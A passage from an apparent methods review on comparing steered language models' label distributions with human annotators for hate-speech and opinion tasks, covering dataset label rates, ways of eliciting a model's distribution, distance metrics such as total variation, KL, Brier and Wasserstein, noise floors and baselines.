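| First round | 488 | 22 | 4.5% |
| Early version with edited posts | 571 | 105 | 18.4% |
| Final version before easy negatives | 704 | 165 | 23.4% |
| Final version with easy negatives | 2,204 | 165 | 7.5% |

The rate rises to about five times its first value and then drops by two thirds, while the laws and policies stay the same. Adding another 1,500 harmless posts would lower it to 4.5% again. Such changes are normal in a dataset meant for training and testing classifiers, but they mean 7.5% doesn't estimate how often people break these rules online. Researchers can still compare a steered model with the dataset if the model labels the same posts. If a developer used 7.5% as a target for a platform's daily traffic, the model would probably flag far too many posts.

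The edited posts may also be clearer than those a moderator usually sees, because their writers were trying to violate a particular definition. A model could do well on them and still do poorly on the ambiguous posts the students started from.

### What the labels for each definition can support

To test steering towards one definition, researchers need to know which posts violate that definition. The dataset has these labels, but Luo and colleagues produced them differently from the overall label.

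The overall label is a majority vote. If most students chose Violates, the researchers pooled all the definitions that any of them had ticked. Suppose two of three students choose Violates, and one ticks only section 318 while the other ticks only YouTube's policy. The post counts as violating both, although each definition has one vote out of three. If only one student had chosen Violates and ticked section 318, the post would count as violating neither.

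This rule makes some sense for training data, where a missed violation may be worse than a doubtful one. But unlike the majority vote, the labels for individual definitions don't simulate a court's decision, because a single student can add section 318 to a post that most of the group would have considered a breach of platform rules at worst. Pooling therefore makes the strictest definitions look broader than a majority vote on each definition would.

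In the second round, the students marked which protected group each post attacked and whether it broke section 318 or 319. The researchers then derived the remaining labels from each definition's list of groups. They explain that nine of the eleven definitions describe very similar behaviour, so they treated that behaviour as the same. The nine appear to be the four human rights codes and the five platform policies, since the students judged the two criminal sections separately.

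All eleven definitions protect six kinds of groups: those based on race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex or gender, sexual orientation, and disability. For a post that attacks Catholics or women, the lists therefore give the same label under all nine homogenised definitions. The labels can differ only for other targets:

- Age appears in the four human rights codes and in Twitter's and YouTube's policies, but not in Meta's, Reddit's or TikTok's.
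- Marital status appears in all four codes but in none of the platform policies.
- Immigration status appears only in Reddit's, TikTok's and YouTube's policies.
- Serious disease appears only in Meta's, TikTok's and Twitter's policies.
- Veteran status appears only in YouTube's policy, and political belief only in the Northwest Territories' code.

These differences between the rules are real, but they don't cover what conduct each rule bans. If TikTok banned a mild insult that Alberta's code allowed, labels based only on the targeted group couldn't reflect that, and a model that labelled the insult correctly under each rule would be marked wrong.

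The method also depends on the keywords the researchers used to recognise the groups, such as "nuns" for religion and "caste" for family affiliation. Their list places "children" and "baby" under sex and gender, which all eleven definitions protect, and not under age. If a student named children as the target, the search could therefore record a violation of Meta's policy even though that policy doesn't protect age.

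Law students, not the platforms' own moderators, applied the platform policies, so the YouTube label records how the students read YouTube's December 2022 policy. Moderators with internal guidelines and past decisions to follow might label the same posts differently.

Luo and colleagues don't report how many posts violate each definition, so the overall label rate for section 318 can't be compared with the rate for YouTube's policy. Their later steering experiment, which used five of the definitions and 709 test posts, doesn't seem to use a separate rate for each definition either. They report the share of violations that the steered model found under each definition, and all five shares are multiples of 1/55, such as 30/55 for section 318 and 42/55 for YouTube's policy. This suggests that they compared every version of the model with the same 55 violations. The reference rate would then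 be 7.8% for both definitions, even though section 318 bans advocating genocide and YouTube's policy protects veterans from insults.

### The same posts under three national laws

Korre and colleagues provide the separate counts that the Canadian dataset lacks. They took 100 posts about women and immigrants that crowd workers had labeled hateful. Three people with training in criminal law, criminology or European law judged whether each post was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and British law. Each spent about ten hours on the task, including three hours studying the laws.

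The researchers published how many posts received three, two, one or no votes for "prosecutable", so we can calculate the rate under several counting rules.

| Law | All three experts | At least two | At least one | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4% | 20% | 52% | 25.3% |
| Italy | 9% | 25% | 42% | 25.3% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 19% | 41% | 22.7% |

Under a majority vote, the share of posts labeled hate speech differs by at most six percentage points between laws. The rule for counting the experts' votes matters much more. For Greek law, the share is 4% if all three experts must agree and 52% if one vote is enough. The rule also changes which law looks strictest, since Greece has the lowest share under unanimity and the highest when one vote is enough. If we pool the votes, Greece and Italy have identical shares.

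The spread is widest for Greece because the experts agreed least about Greek law. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.19, compared with 0.42 for Italy and 0.43 for the United Kingdom. Much of the difficulty was in deciding whether a short post could incite violence. Two experts thought "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall" didn't necessarily have a racial motive, but the third called it prosecutable because of the political climate and the reference to the wall on the Mexican border. Korre and colleagues don't regard either reading as wrong, and they conclude that the guidelines should state whether annotators may use such background knowledge.

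By contrast, replacing "hateful" with "prosecutable" changes most labels under every law. Crowd workers had called all 100 posts hateful, but a majority of the experts considered only 19 to 25 of them prosecutable. The annotators changed along with the definition, as in the Canadian data, but this gap is much larger than any gap between the three laws.

Laws with similar totals can still cover different posts. Korre and colleagues report that the Italian law doesn't cover gender, which puts many attacks on women outside its scope. They also found that many attacks on immigrants counted as prosecutable under British law but not under Greek or Italian law. We would therefore expect fewer prosecutable posts in Italy than in the United Kingdom, but by majority vote there were 25 in Italy and 19 in the United Kingdom. Either the Italian law must cover other posts that the British law doesn't,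 or the experts applied it more broadly. We can't tell which from the totals, but comparing the experts' labels post by post could show where the laws differ.

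## How is a model's own label distribution obtained?

Comparing a steered model with annotators requires label distributions for both. Researchers can obtain the model's distribution in four ways, which often give different results for the same model and post.

Suppose a developer steers a model with a prompt that contains YouTube's policy, the post "Schools should ban headscarves" and the question "Does this post break the policy? Answer Yes, No or Unsure." The model's numbers in this example are invented.

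### Four procedures for one post

A researcher can calculate a model's label distribution from its token probabilities. A token is a unit of text, often a short word. Before the model writes its first token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the three labels get 54% for Yes, 18% for No and 8% for Unsure. The other 20% belongs to tokens such as "The" or "I", which would start a different kind of answer. Dividing each label's probability by the three labels' total of 80% gives 67.5% Yes, 22.5% No and 10% Unsure.

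Reading a model's label probabilities directly takes one run and has no sampling error, but some companies don't let users see the probabilities. The method suits models that answer immediately. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of Yes depends on that reasoning, and another run might give a different figure.

**Repeated sampling** means asking the same question many times, in a new conversation each time, and counting the labels. If the model answers in one token, the share of each label approaches its token probability as the number of answers grows. With 10 answers, the share of Yes is typically off by about 15 percentage points, and with 100, by about 5. Sampling also works when the probabilities are hidden or the model reasons before it answers.

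A researcher can ask the model to simulate 30 annotators and write one letter for each. If the reply contains 17 Y's, 10 N's and 3 U's, the distribution is 57% Yes, 33% No and 10% Unsure. The 30 answers aren't independent, because the model conditions each letter on the earlier ones.

The researcher can also ask the model what percentage of annotators would choose each label, and the model writes, for example, "Yes 55%, No 35%, Unsure 10%". These stated percentages have no sampling noise, but they are the model's estimate of how other people would label the post, while token probabilities and repeated sampling show how the model itself labels it. A model that estimates the annotators' split correctly may still answer Yes every time a moderator asks it to label the post.

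### Temperature

When a model samples its answers, a setting called temperature controls how varied they are. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. This is what happens to the three labels in our example:

| Temperature | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 79% | 16% | 5% |
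| 1 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 29% | 20% |

At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its most probable answer. Changing the temperature alters how evenly the probability is spread across labels but not which label is most probable, so it can't correct a model whose most probable label is wrong. Sampling at 0.7 makes the model appear more one-sided than reading its token probabilities directly.

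### Answers outside the allowed set

A model may also refuse to answer or write "It depends". If the researcher drops such answers and rescales the rest, a model that refuses 96% of the time, answers Yes 3% of the time and answers No 1% of the time will seem to clearly favor Yes (75%). *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) avoids this by treating invalid answers as a separate outcome with a target share of zero, so each one counts as an error. Counting refusals as Unsure would be a mistake, because annotators who choose Unsure have judged the post and found it unclear.

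A model's label distribution is harder to obtain for open-ended questions, since "umbrella" and "parasol" are different tokens with nearly the same meaning. Jo tried computing the probability of each answer on a fixed list, and also tried generating 100 answers and grouping those that mean the same. The baseline model gave every answer on the fixed list a probability close to zero, and rescaling such small numbers can turn tiny differences into large ones.

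### From one post to many

A researcher can get an overall label rate by averaging the model's probabilities across posts or by counting its most probable answer on each post. The two methods can give different rates, as pooled votes and majority labels do. If the model gives Yes 30% and No 60% on each of 100 posts, the average is 30% Yes but the count is 0% Yes. A developer who runs the model at temperature 0 will get 0% Yes, however closely its probabilities match the annotators' votes.

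### How much the procedure matters

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared token probabilities, 30-answer sequences and stated percentages. They first gave the model a biased coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip, which required no knowledge of people. The model's token probabilities were still far from the probability in the prompt, while its sequences and stated percentages came much closer.

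They then used three sets of survey questions:

- OpinionQA: 100 contentious questions from American surveys, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and white respondents.
- GlobalOpinionQA: 100 questions from international surveys on which countries disagree strongly.
- NYT Book Opinions: 235 books, which 346 people rated from 1 to 4 for how likely they were to read them.

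The researchers steered the models with two kinds of prompts. For persona steering, they instructed the model to answer as a member of a group, such as Democrats. For few-shot steering, they added five similar questions along with the group's real answer distributions.

The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers. This is the share of probability that would have to move between answers to make the two distributions equal, so 0 is a perfect match.

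| Model | Stated percentages | 30-answer sequence | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, adjusted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available | not available |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available | not available |

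Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.363. GPT-4 does much worse than this uniform guess when scored on its token probabilities, and much better when scored on its stated percentages. A researcher who tried only one procedure could have concluded that GPT-4 can predict what these groups believe or that it can't, depending on the procedure.

Adjusting the temperature halves GPT-4's distance from the human answers, which suggests that its main problem was putting nearly all the probability on one or two answers. But the researchers chose the temperature that brought the model closest to the human answers, which a developer without those answers couldn't do. Llama 3 hardly improved even when its temperature was chosen this way.

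Meister and colleagues also report a distance of 0.712 for a guess that puts all its probability on the group's most popular answer. This number seems to be a mistake. The distance of such a guess is one minus the share of people who chose that answer, so 0.712 would mean that only 29% chose it on average. For the book ratings, the reported distance of 0.700 would imply a share of 30%. With four possible ratings and a top share of 30%, people's answers would be at most 0.15 from a uniform guess, but the paper reports 0.223. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4's token probabilities are any better than always guessing the most popular answer.

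The averages also hide large differences between topics. On OpinionQA, persona steering reduced the distance for GPT-4's stated percentages from 0.400 to 0.181. On the book ratings, it raised the distance from 0.230 to 0.248, slightly worse than a uniform guess. Stereotyping is part of the reason. Models playing Democrats gave "very unlikely to read" a probability of 13% on average, but 33% of real Democrats' ratings were "very unlikely". Few-shot steering reduced this error and lowered GPT-4's distance on the book ratings to 0.208.

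### Knowing a distribution and sampling from it

Meister and colleagues call the difference between a model's stated percentages and its simulated answers the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They measure it by how much larger the distance is for the 30-answer sequence than for the stated percentages. The gap is about 21% for GPT-4 (0.278 ÷ 0.229 − 1) and ranges from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Opus.

Some of the gap comes from the small number of answers. Even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average, and the formula doesn't correct for this. Arabi and colleagues correct for it by subtracting the distance that a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws, and they still find a gap. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on several common families of distributions. In five of these families, it described at least 90% of the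 distributions correctly, but its samples were far off. When the prompt specified a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The larger models they tested were no better at sampling.

The error is in the model's probabilities, so more samples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution. Changing the prompt or the decoding rule helped little, and the best method without training removed 19% of the error. A developer who needs labels in the right proportions can avoid the problem by asking the model for percentages and using a random number generator to pick labels in those proportions, as Meister and colleagues suggest.

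They also compared the models with people. For OpinionQA and the books, crowd workers guessed how a group had answered, with four guesses per question. The workers' average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same two datasets. The researchers don't consider GPT-4's lower distance a success, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of their political opponents, and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses. The workers weren't significantly better at guessing about their own group. A good substitute for a survey would have to do much better than 0.250.

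### Newer measurements

The models that Meister and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones are overconfident too. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same three sources of questions with newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their scores imply a distance of about 0.55 between GPT-4.1's token probabilities and the human answers on OpinionQA with persona steering. GPT-4's distance in the same setting was 0.51.

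For three open models steered to answer as people from 66 countries and regions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability on 37% of questions. Adjusting the temperature can't remove this mismatch because it doesn't change which answer has the highest token probability.

Token probabilities, like stated percentages, can show what people believe. When Liu and colleagues scored only the favourite answers, by how close they came to the most popular human answer, the two procedures did about equally well. For Llama 3.1, token probabilities were slightly better (0.813 against 0.791, where 1 is perfect). The advantage of stated percentages was that they were spread out, as human answers are. They were a little too spread out, so they suit evenly divided populations. Without steering, one model's stated percentages matched Mongolia second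 best among the 66 countries and regions. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers were nearly uniform.

The best method depends on the model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds that stated percentages work better than repeated sampling for most general-purpose models, but that models trained on human behaviour tend to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated percentages. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), token probabilities from small Llama models, once corrected with human data, gave the best match in 10 of 24 settings.

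Researchers haven't settled on one procedure. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages, while *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, uses the model's internal probabilities. If two such studies disagree about how well models represent a country, the difference in procedure may be the cause.

### Predicting how annotators split

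Survey questions ask for opinions, but the same procedures apply to labels. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can predict what share of annotators will choose a label, and whether reasoning helps. They compared three kinds of reasoning:

- Models trained on human feedback, meaning people's preferences between answers, that reply immediately.
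- The same models with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells them to write out their reasoning first.
- Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose training rewards answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to maths problems. These reason at length without a special prompt.

The researchers tested models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with and without five example posts. They estimated label distributions from both stated percentages and 10 repeated samples. The five datasets covered hate speech on Gab; positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in online comments; and preferences between chatbot replies. One planned model refused to classify hate speech, so they replaced it with another built on the same base.

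The researchers took 1,000 random items and 200 split items from each dataset. On each split item, at least two annotators disagreed with the majority, and the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes. Stated percentages were closer to the annotators' label distribution on the split items than repeated sampling was in 98% of comparisons. But the sampling prompt, unlike the percentage prompt, asked which label most annotators would choose. If 60% of annotators say Yes, a perfect model should answer Yes all 10 times, which the researchers would record as 100%. So this result doesn't show that sampling is worse when the prompt asks for one annotator's label.

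The comparison of reasoning methods avoids this problem because it uses only stated percentages. On split items, the reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards beat those trained on human feedback in just 18% of 50 comparisons. Chain-of-thought beat an immediate answer in 70%. We can see how large the differences are by averaging the published errors across the five datasets and all model sizes:

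| Average error on split items, in percentage points | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, immediate answer | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| Human feedback, chain-of-thought | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Verifiable rewards, long reasoning | 24.6 | 26.4 |

The reasoning models are only about three points worse than chain-of-thought in both columns. Without examples, they are slightly better than models that answer immediately. Chain-of-thought helps by five points without examples and by less than one point with them.

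All these errors are large. Every split item has between one third and two thirds of its votes for each label, so always answering 50% would be wrong by at most 17 points. Every average error in the table is larger than that. The comparison slightly favours the 50% answer, because it relies on the researchers having picked items with split votes, and the models weren't given that information. Still, a developer who wants a model to find controversial posts needs it to identify them without that information.

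The pattern partly reverses on the random items. For hate speech without examples, the reasoning models had the smallest average error (17.7 points, compared with 20.3 for chain-of-thought and 22.9 for immediate answers). Annotators agree on many of these posts, so a model that rarely predicts disagreement will often be right. Yet in the published version's abstract, Ni and colleagues state that this kind of reasoning "degrades performance in disagreement modeling", without limiting the claim to split items.

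To look for a cause, they read the answers to 40 items on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1 assumed that all annotators would apply the guideline in the same way, while V3 considered their different backgrounds. R1's assumption is a mistake when annotators give their personal views, but it could be an advantage if the feedback source is a detailed rule, since Röttger and colleagues found that annotators with detailed guidelines rarely disagree.

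### Fallback labels

Counts of top answers can also be wrong because the instructions favour one label. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. If a comment was unclear, the models were to choose "Other" for topic, "Neutral" for sentiment, and "No" for hatefulness and sarcasm. Human annotators labelled 500 of the comments under the same guidelines.

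| Label | Humans | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic "Other" | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| Sentiment "Neutral" | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| Hateful "Yes" | 46 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 26 |

Three of the four models overused the fallback labels, "Other" and "Neutral", and flagged less than a quarter as many hateful comments as the humans did. Claude also flagged too few, but it used the fallback labels much less often than the humans and labeled 231 comments negative, compared with their 90. The paper averages the four models for its main results, which hides these opposite errors.

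Pramanik and colleagues attribute the models' overuse of fallback labels to the instructions, but they didn't test the models without the fallback rule. The humans had the same rule and used those labels less often than three of the models did. The models' prompt also told them to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate, a line missing from the guidelines. This could explain some of the extra "Neutral" labels, but not why Claude used so few.

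Unsure can become a fallback label too. Luo and colleagues let their law students choose Unclear only for hateful or violent language that lacked context. If a prompt instructs a model to answer Unsure whenever it is uncertain, the model may use the label far more often than the students did, even if its interpretation of the policy matches theirs. Researchers could measure this effect by having the model label the same posts with and without that instruction.

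## How is the distance between two label distributions calculated?

Suppose 60% of a post's annotators answer Yes, 30% No and 10% Unsure, while a steered model gives Yes 80%, No 10% and Unsure 10%. We write the annotators' distribution as P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the model's as Q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Several formulas express the gap between P and Q as one number, and each weights some errors more heavily than others.

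### Total variation distance

The simplest measure adds up the absolute differences between the shares and halves the sum:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)| = ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.20

The sign Σ means we add the results for every label y. We halve the sum because probability missing from one label is added to another, so each error would otherwise count twice. A score of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no label in common. The score depends only on the size of the error, so shifting 20 percentage points from No to Yes has the same effect as shifting them from No to Unsure.

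The same measure appears under other names. In the Learning With Disagreements competition, teams predict how annotators will label a set of texts. Its third edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), scored unordered labels by Manhattan distance. This is total variation without the halving, so our example would score 0.40. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) proposes "soft accuracy", which adds up the smaller of the two shares for each label (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.80). For a single post, it always equals one minus the total variation distance, and it can be read as the share of annotators' judgements that the model predicted correctly, here 80%.

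### Measures based on logarithms

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two shares of each label as a ratio:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) ÷ Q(y))

With base-2 logarithms, our example gives 0.6 × log(0.75) + 0.3 × log(3) + 0 = 0.23. The order matters, since KL(Q, P) is only 0.17. With the annotators first, as is usual, KL divergence penalizes a model most for giving very little probability to an answer people chose. If the model's distribution had been (0.8, 0.2, 0), the total variation distance would still be 0.20, but the KL divergence would be infinite, because 10% of annotators chose a label to which the model gave zero probability.

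Zeros are common. A model sampled ten times may never answer Unsure, and a model that states percentages may write "Unsure 0%". Researchers usually replace the zero with a tiny number, but then the score depends on the number they choose. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini grade Instagram comments as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. They could see only the model's 15 most probable tokens, and for 97% of the comments at least one of the three labels was not among them. They set the missing probabilities to one billionth and warn that the model's score mostly reflects this constant.

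The score was cross-entropy, also called the log score, which is −Σ P(y) × log Q(y). It equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on how divided the annotators are. A perfect model therefore scores 0 only when the annotators are unanimous, although Bisharat and colleagues describe 0 as a perfect match for all their measures. Suppose annotators split evenly between Yes and No on one post, and a model gives each label 50%. Its cross-entropy is 1 (in base 2). If every annotator says Yes on another post and the model gives Yes only 60%, its cross-entropy is 0.74, which looks better even though the prediction is worse. The extra term cancels out when we compare two models on the same posts, but it makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.

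The first two editions of the shared task used cross-entropy. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped it, citing a 2024 assessment in which Rizzi and colleagues found that it had several counterintuitive properties. Rizzi and colleagues considered Manhattan distance and Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) more suitable for tasks with two labels, and noted that the measures they analysed have limitations with more than two.

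Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the infinite scores by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. In our example, the average M is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

JS divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

JS distance = √(JS divergence)

M gives a nonzero probability to every label that P or Q does, so no ratio has a zero denominator. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the result. But the result does depend on the base of the logarithm. As Kurniawan and colleagues note, the highest possible divergence is 1 in base 2 and 0.69 with natural logarithms. For P and Q, the divergence is 0.048 and the distance is 0.22 in base 2, while with natural logarithms they are 0.033 and 0.18. A paper therefore has to state the base and whether it took the square root, or readers could mistake one of these four numbers for another and misjudge the error by a factor of more than six.

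### The Brier score

The Brier score adds up the squared differences:

Brier = Σ (P(y) − Q(y))² = 0.04 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.08

Squaring gives large errors more weight than small ones. The answer (0.8, 0.2, 0) is 10 points too low on each of two labels instead of 20 points too low on one, so its Brier score is lower, at 0.06. Its total variation distance is the same, however, and its KL divergence is infinite. Brier scores range from 0 to 2 and tend to be small, so a Brier score of 0.08 does not indicate a closer match than a total variation distance of 0.20.

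### Ordered labels

None of these formulas takes account of the order of the labels. If annotators rate sarcasm from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely), predicting 2 when they chose 1 should cost less than predicting 6. Wasserstein distance measures this. It is the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, which Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, define as the amount of probability moved times the distance. For labels one step apart, we can calculate it from cumulative shares, meaning the share of answers at or below each point k of the scale:

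W = Σ |cumulative share of P up to k − cumulative share of Q up to k|

In one of the shared task's examples, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm of the reply 1, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose one model puts all its probability on 1, and another puts half on 1 and half on 6. Both are at a total variation distance of 0.50 from the annotators' distribution. Matching that distribution means moving 25% of the first model's probability by one step and 25% by two, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.75. For the second model, 25% must move three steps and 25% four, so the distance is 1.75.

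The maximum Wasserstein distance depends on the length of the rating scale, so Leonardelli and colleagues warn against comparing distances across datasets. The best system's distance was 0.746 for rating sarcasm, where the maximum is 5, and 0.983 for rating whether two questions mean the same thing, where ratings ran from −5 to 5 and the maximum is 10. The second distance is larger but is a smaller fraction of its maximum.

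Hate speech labels often don't form a scale. HateXplain's labels plausibly run from normal through offensive to hate speech, but Yes, No and Unsure are harder to order. If we put Unsure between the other two, our original example has a Wasserstein distance of 0.40, because 20 percentage points move two steps from No to Yes. If we put Unsure last, they move only one step and the distance is 0.20. The law students in the Canadian dataset used Unclear for posts that lacked context. A lack of context isn't a midpoint between breaking a rule and obeying it, so total variation suits their labels better.

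### Different errors with the same score

Suppose the annotators' labels for another post have the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). One model assigns probability 1 to Yes, and another assigns slightly more probability to No than to Yes.

| | (1, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | Yes, like the majority | No, unlike the majority |
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.14 | 0.18 |
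| KL divergence, base 2 | infinite | 0.30 |
| JS distance, base 2 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Total variation is the same for both models. The first is closer to the annotators by the Brier score, but the second is closer by KL divergence and JS distance, because the first gives no probability to the labels that 30% of the annotators chose. A moderator who sees only the top label would get the right one from the first model and the wrong one from the second. A developer who wanted to know whether the post is controversial would learn more from the second.

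Researchers therefore often report a distance together with a measure of how well the top answers match. The 2023 edition of the shared task paired cross-entropy with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of posts flagged by the model that the majority of annotators also flagged. Recall is the share of posts flagged by the majority that the model also flagged.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

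If the majority flagged 10 posts out of 100, and a model flags 20 posts including 8 of those 10, its precision is 40%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 0.53. It matches the majority label on 86 posts. A model that never flags anything matches it on 90 but has an F1 of 0, so F1 is more useful than accuracy when violations are rare. With several labels, researchers can take the unweighted average of each label's F1, called macro-F1, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

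F1 can also miss large differences. Bisharat and colleagues trained a model on the majority labels of the Instagram comments, then adjusted its probabilities to fit the annotators' label distributions without retraining it. The adjustment made the probabilities much less overconfident and reduced the average total variation distance from 0.318 to 0.233, but macro-F1, which scores only the top answers, hardly changed (0.685 before, 0.682 after).

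An average distance also doesn't show which posts the errors are on. The models in this study did worst on comments where all five annotators agreed, with Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34, and best on comments with a three-to-two split, with scores of 0.06 to 0.07. Models trained on divided votes rarely give any answer a probability near 1, so they do badly when annotators are unanimous. A steered model that did the same would do badly on a detailed legal rule if trained annotators mostly agree about what the rule bans.

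We could check whether a model is more uncertain about the posts that annotators disagree on by correlating its uncertainty with their disagreement. Kurniawan and colleagues include a measure of this kind. Bisharat and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.12, even for a model trained on the annotators' label distributions. That model's average distance of 0.233 was good for this dataset, but the model barely distinguished controversial comments from clear ones.

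Researchers also have to calculate the distance for each text before averaging; otherwise they are only comparing overall label rates. In an irony dataset that Bisharat and colleagues used, men called 32.3% of the texts ironic and women 30.4%, a distance of only 0.02. But the men's majority label differed from the women's on 26% of the texts.

### Why a perfect model doesn't score zero

So far we have treated the annotators' shares as exact. But a dataset usually has only a few votes per post, and these are a small sample of what people think. Suppose a population is evenly divided between Yes and No, and a perfect model gives each answer 50%. Three people vote:

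- One time in four, all three agree. The dataset records 100% for one label, and the model's total variation distance from it is 0.50.
- Three times in four, they split two to one. The dataset records 67% and 33%, and the distance is 0.17.

The expected distance is ¼ × 0.50 + ¾ × 0.17 = 0.25, even though the model has made no error. Researchers call the expected distance for a perfect model the noise floor. It falls slowly as the number of annotators grows and is lower when the population is less divided.

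| Annotators per post | Population split 50/50 | Population split 80/20 | Population split 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On evenly divided posts, halving the floor takes about four times as many annotators. A distance of 0.20 from the votes of three people could be the best any model can do, while the same distance from the votes of a hundred people would be a real error.

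With few votes, a wrong model can even score better than a perfect one. Suppose 10% of a population would call a post hate speech, and three people vote. All three will say No 73% of the time. A model that correctly gives Yes 10% has an expected total variation distance of 0.146, while a model that gives Yes 0% has a better expected distance of 0.10. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, since its expected value is 0.06 for the correct model and 0.08 for the one that always says No. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that any answer other than the true shares scores worse on average. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper, so the shared task lost this useful property when it replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance.

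This could affect the rankings, because the shared task's irony dataset, MultiPICo, has only about five votes per text. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, one of the two teams that tied for first place had trained its model to minimise Manhattan distance directly. This pushes predictions towards the typical recorded vote, which may leave out a small minority, and one can't tell from the score whether that happened.

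The Brier score also has a noise floor, which for a post with n votes is (1 − Σ P(y)²) ÷ n, where P now stands for the population's true shares. Bisharat and colleagues estimated an average floor of 0.069 for their Instagram comments, which had five votes each. Their best model scored 0.136, so about half of its apparent error could be noise from the votes.

The true floor is probably higher. Bisharat and colleagues didn't know the population's shares, so they put the recorded shares into the formula, and a few votes tend to be more unanimous than the population. If five people drawn from an evenly divided population vote, all five agree one time in 16, and the formula then gives a floor of 0. On average, using the recorded shares lowers the estimate by a fifth. Dividing by four instead of five corrects for this and raises the floor to about 0.086. The researchers checked their figure with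 a simulation, but it drew votes from the same recorded shares and so had the same bias.

Researchers also introduce noise when they estimate the model's label distribution from a small sample, as Meister and colleagues did with their 30-answer sequences.

### Baselines and confidence intervals

A score can be compared with a noise floor, which shows how good it could be, and with a baseline, which is the score of a guess made without any knowledge of the posts. In our first example, a guess of one third for each of the three labels would have a total variation distance of 0.27, so the model's 0.20 is only a modest improvement.

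The uniform guess is too easy to beat when one label dominates. Law students labelled 488 posts in the Canadian dataset, and if unclear posts count as No, the majority label is Yes for only about 22 of them. A guess of 50% Yes and 50% No would have an average distance of 0.50 from the majority labels, while a model that always answered No, regardless of what the post said, would have a distance of 0.045. A steered model with a distance of 0.10 would therefore look excellent beside the uniform guess but be worse than the model that always answers No.

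For this reason, the shared task also used a baseline that gives every item the most frequent distribution in the training data. On MultiPICo, the results in total variation distance (half the published figures) were:

| System | Distance |
|---|---|
| Best team | 0.211 |
| Most frequent distribution | 0.259 |
| Random prediction | 0.344 |

The best team's distance was 39% lower than the random prediction's but only 19% lower than the stronger baseline's, and two teams did worse than that baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues don't report a noise floor, but if a typical text split its readers 80/20, a perfect model would score about 0.13, and the best team would have closed more than a third of the gap between the stronger baseline and a perfect model.

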